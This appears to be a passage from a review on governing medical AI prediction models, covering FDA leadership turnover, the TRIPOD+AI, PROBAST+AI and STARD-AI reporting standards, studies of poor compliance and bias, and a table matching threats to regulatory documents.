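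The Trump administration withdrew its nominee for FDA commissioner in November, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. In December, RAPS reported that Sara Brenner would return as acting commissioner to replace Kyle Diamantas, who was leaving.

These changes do not affect the legal status of existing rules. They may slow decisions about unfinished ones, including the draft drug guidance and the approach to generative AI, but nobody has shown that turnover caused the delay. The FDA often takes years to finish a guidance, and Diamantas had said that AI remained a top priority.

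Under an executive order from September 2026, the FDA (2026) now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Both terms appear on its website, so searches for these documents may need to include both.

### Standards that clinicians and journals can apply

Three standards help readers judge published models, and each has a different purpose.

*TRIPOD+AI*, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for reporting studies that develop or test a prediction model. It replaced a 2015 version and applies to both regression and machine learning. Researchers should report where the data came from, how they handled missing values, how many patients and cases they had, how well the model was calibrated and whether it worked equally well in different groups. They should also say whether others can obtain the data and code.

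*PROBAST+AI*, published in 2025, helps readers judge whether a study's methods are sound. Readers answer 16 questions about how researchers developed the model and 18 about how they evaluated it. The questions cover four areas, and the table gives an example of each from earlier sections.

| Area | Typical question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Participants and data | Did the data come from suitable sources? | COVID-19 X-rays came from different places than the other X-rays |
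| Predictors | Would each input be available when doctors need the prediction? | The first Epic sepsis model used antibiotics that doctors had already prescribed |
| Outcome | Did the researchers measure the right thing? | An algorithm predicted the cost of care instead of the need for it |
| Analysis | Were there enough cases? | Accuracy in obstetric patients depended on a single case of sepsis |

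*STARD-AI*, published in 2025, is a 40-item checklist for reporting how accurately an AI test detects a condition, compared with the best available method. For a model that looks for lung cancer on scans, researchers should report how they chose the patients, who decided which of them had cancer, and how they separated training data from test data.

A fully reported study can still be badly designed, so readers need PROBAST+AI as well as the checklists. None of the three suits a claim that a treatment works better in one group than in another. ICEMAN and the PATH statement cover those claims, TARGET covers emulated trials, and CREST has been proposed for patient clusters.

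### How well do studies comply?

Constanza Andaur Navarro and colleagues examined 152 studies that used machine learning to build medical prediction models, all published in 2018 and 2019, before these standards. The typical study reported only 39% of the items in the 2015 version of TRIPOD. The team rated 87% of the analyses at high risk of bias using the original PROBAST. More than half of the models had too few cases for the number of inputs considered.

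These problems continued during the pandemic. A review led by Laure Wynants covered 606 models for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course, and rated only 29 (5%) at low risk of bias.

Models rated at high risk of bias do seem to perform worse in new patients. In 2021, Esmee Venema and colleagues rated 556 models for heart and blood vessel disease and checked how they performed in new patients. Models with a low risk of bias typically lost 0.9% of their ability to rank patients, while those with a high risk lost 11.7%. The 0.9% figure is less certain because only 20 models were in the low-risk group.

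These studies used the older standards, and it is too early to tell whether the new ones have improved research. An author can tick every box on a checklist without providing the information in the paper, and a language model can now fill in the checklist within seconds. Journals could help by checking completed checklists against the paper.

The table below lists the documents that address each threat. They leave the widest gap for the last threat, because a company can often sell an AI device, and a laboratory can offer a test, without showing that patients do better.

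| Threat | Documents that address it | Legal force | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | EMA subgroup guideline; PROBAST+AI | Guidance; voluntary | Researchers who search existing data need not disclose every analysis they ran |
| Artefact | FDA guidance on measuring biomarkers; EU diagnostics regulation; STARD-AI | Guidance; law; voluntary | Outsiders rarely rerun the analysis from the raw data |
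| Confounding | M14; TARGET | Guidance; voluntary | M14 covers drug safety, not claims about who benefits more |
| Dataset shift | FDA change control plans; EU AI Act; PROBAST+AI | Law with guidance; law, delayed for devices; voluntary | Hospital-built models get little outside review, and many hospitals cannot monitor the models they use |
| No benefit to patients | Drug approval laws; NICE evidence standards | Law; guidance | Many devices and laboratory tests need no trial of patient outcomes, and nobody reviews findings that doctors act on directly |
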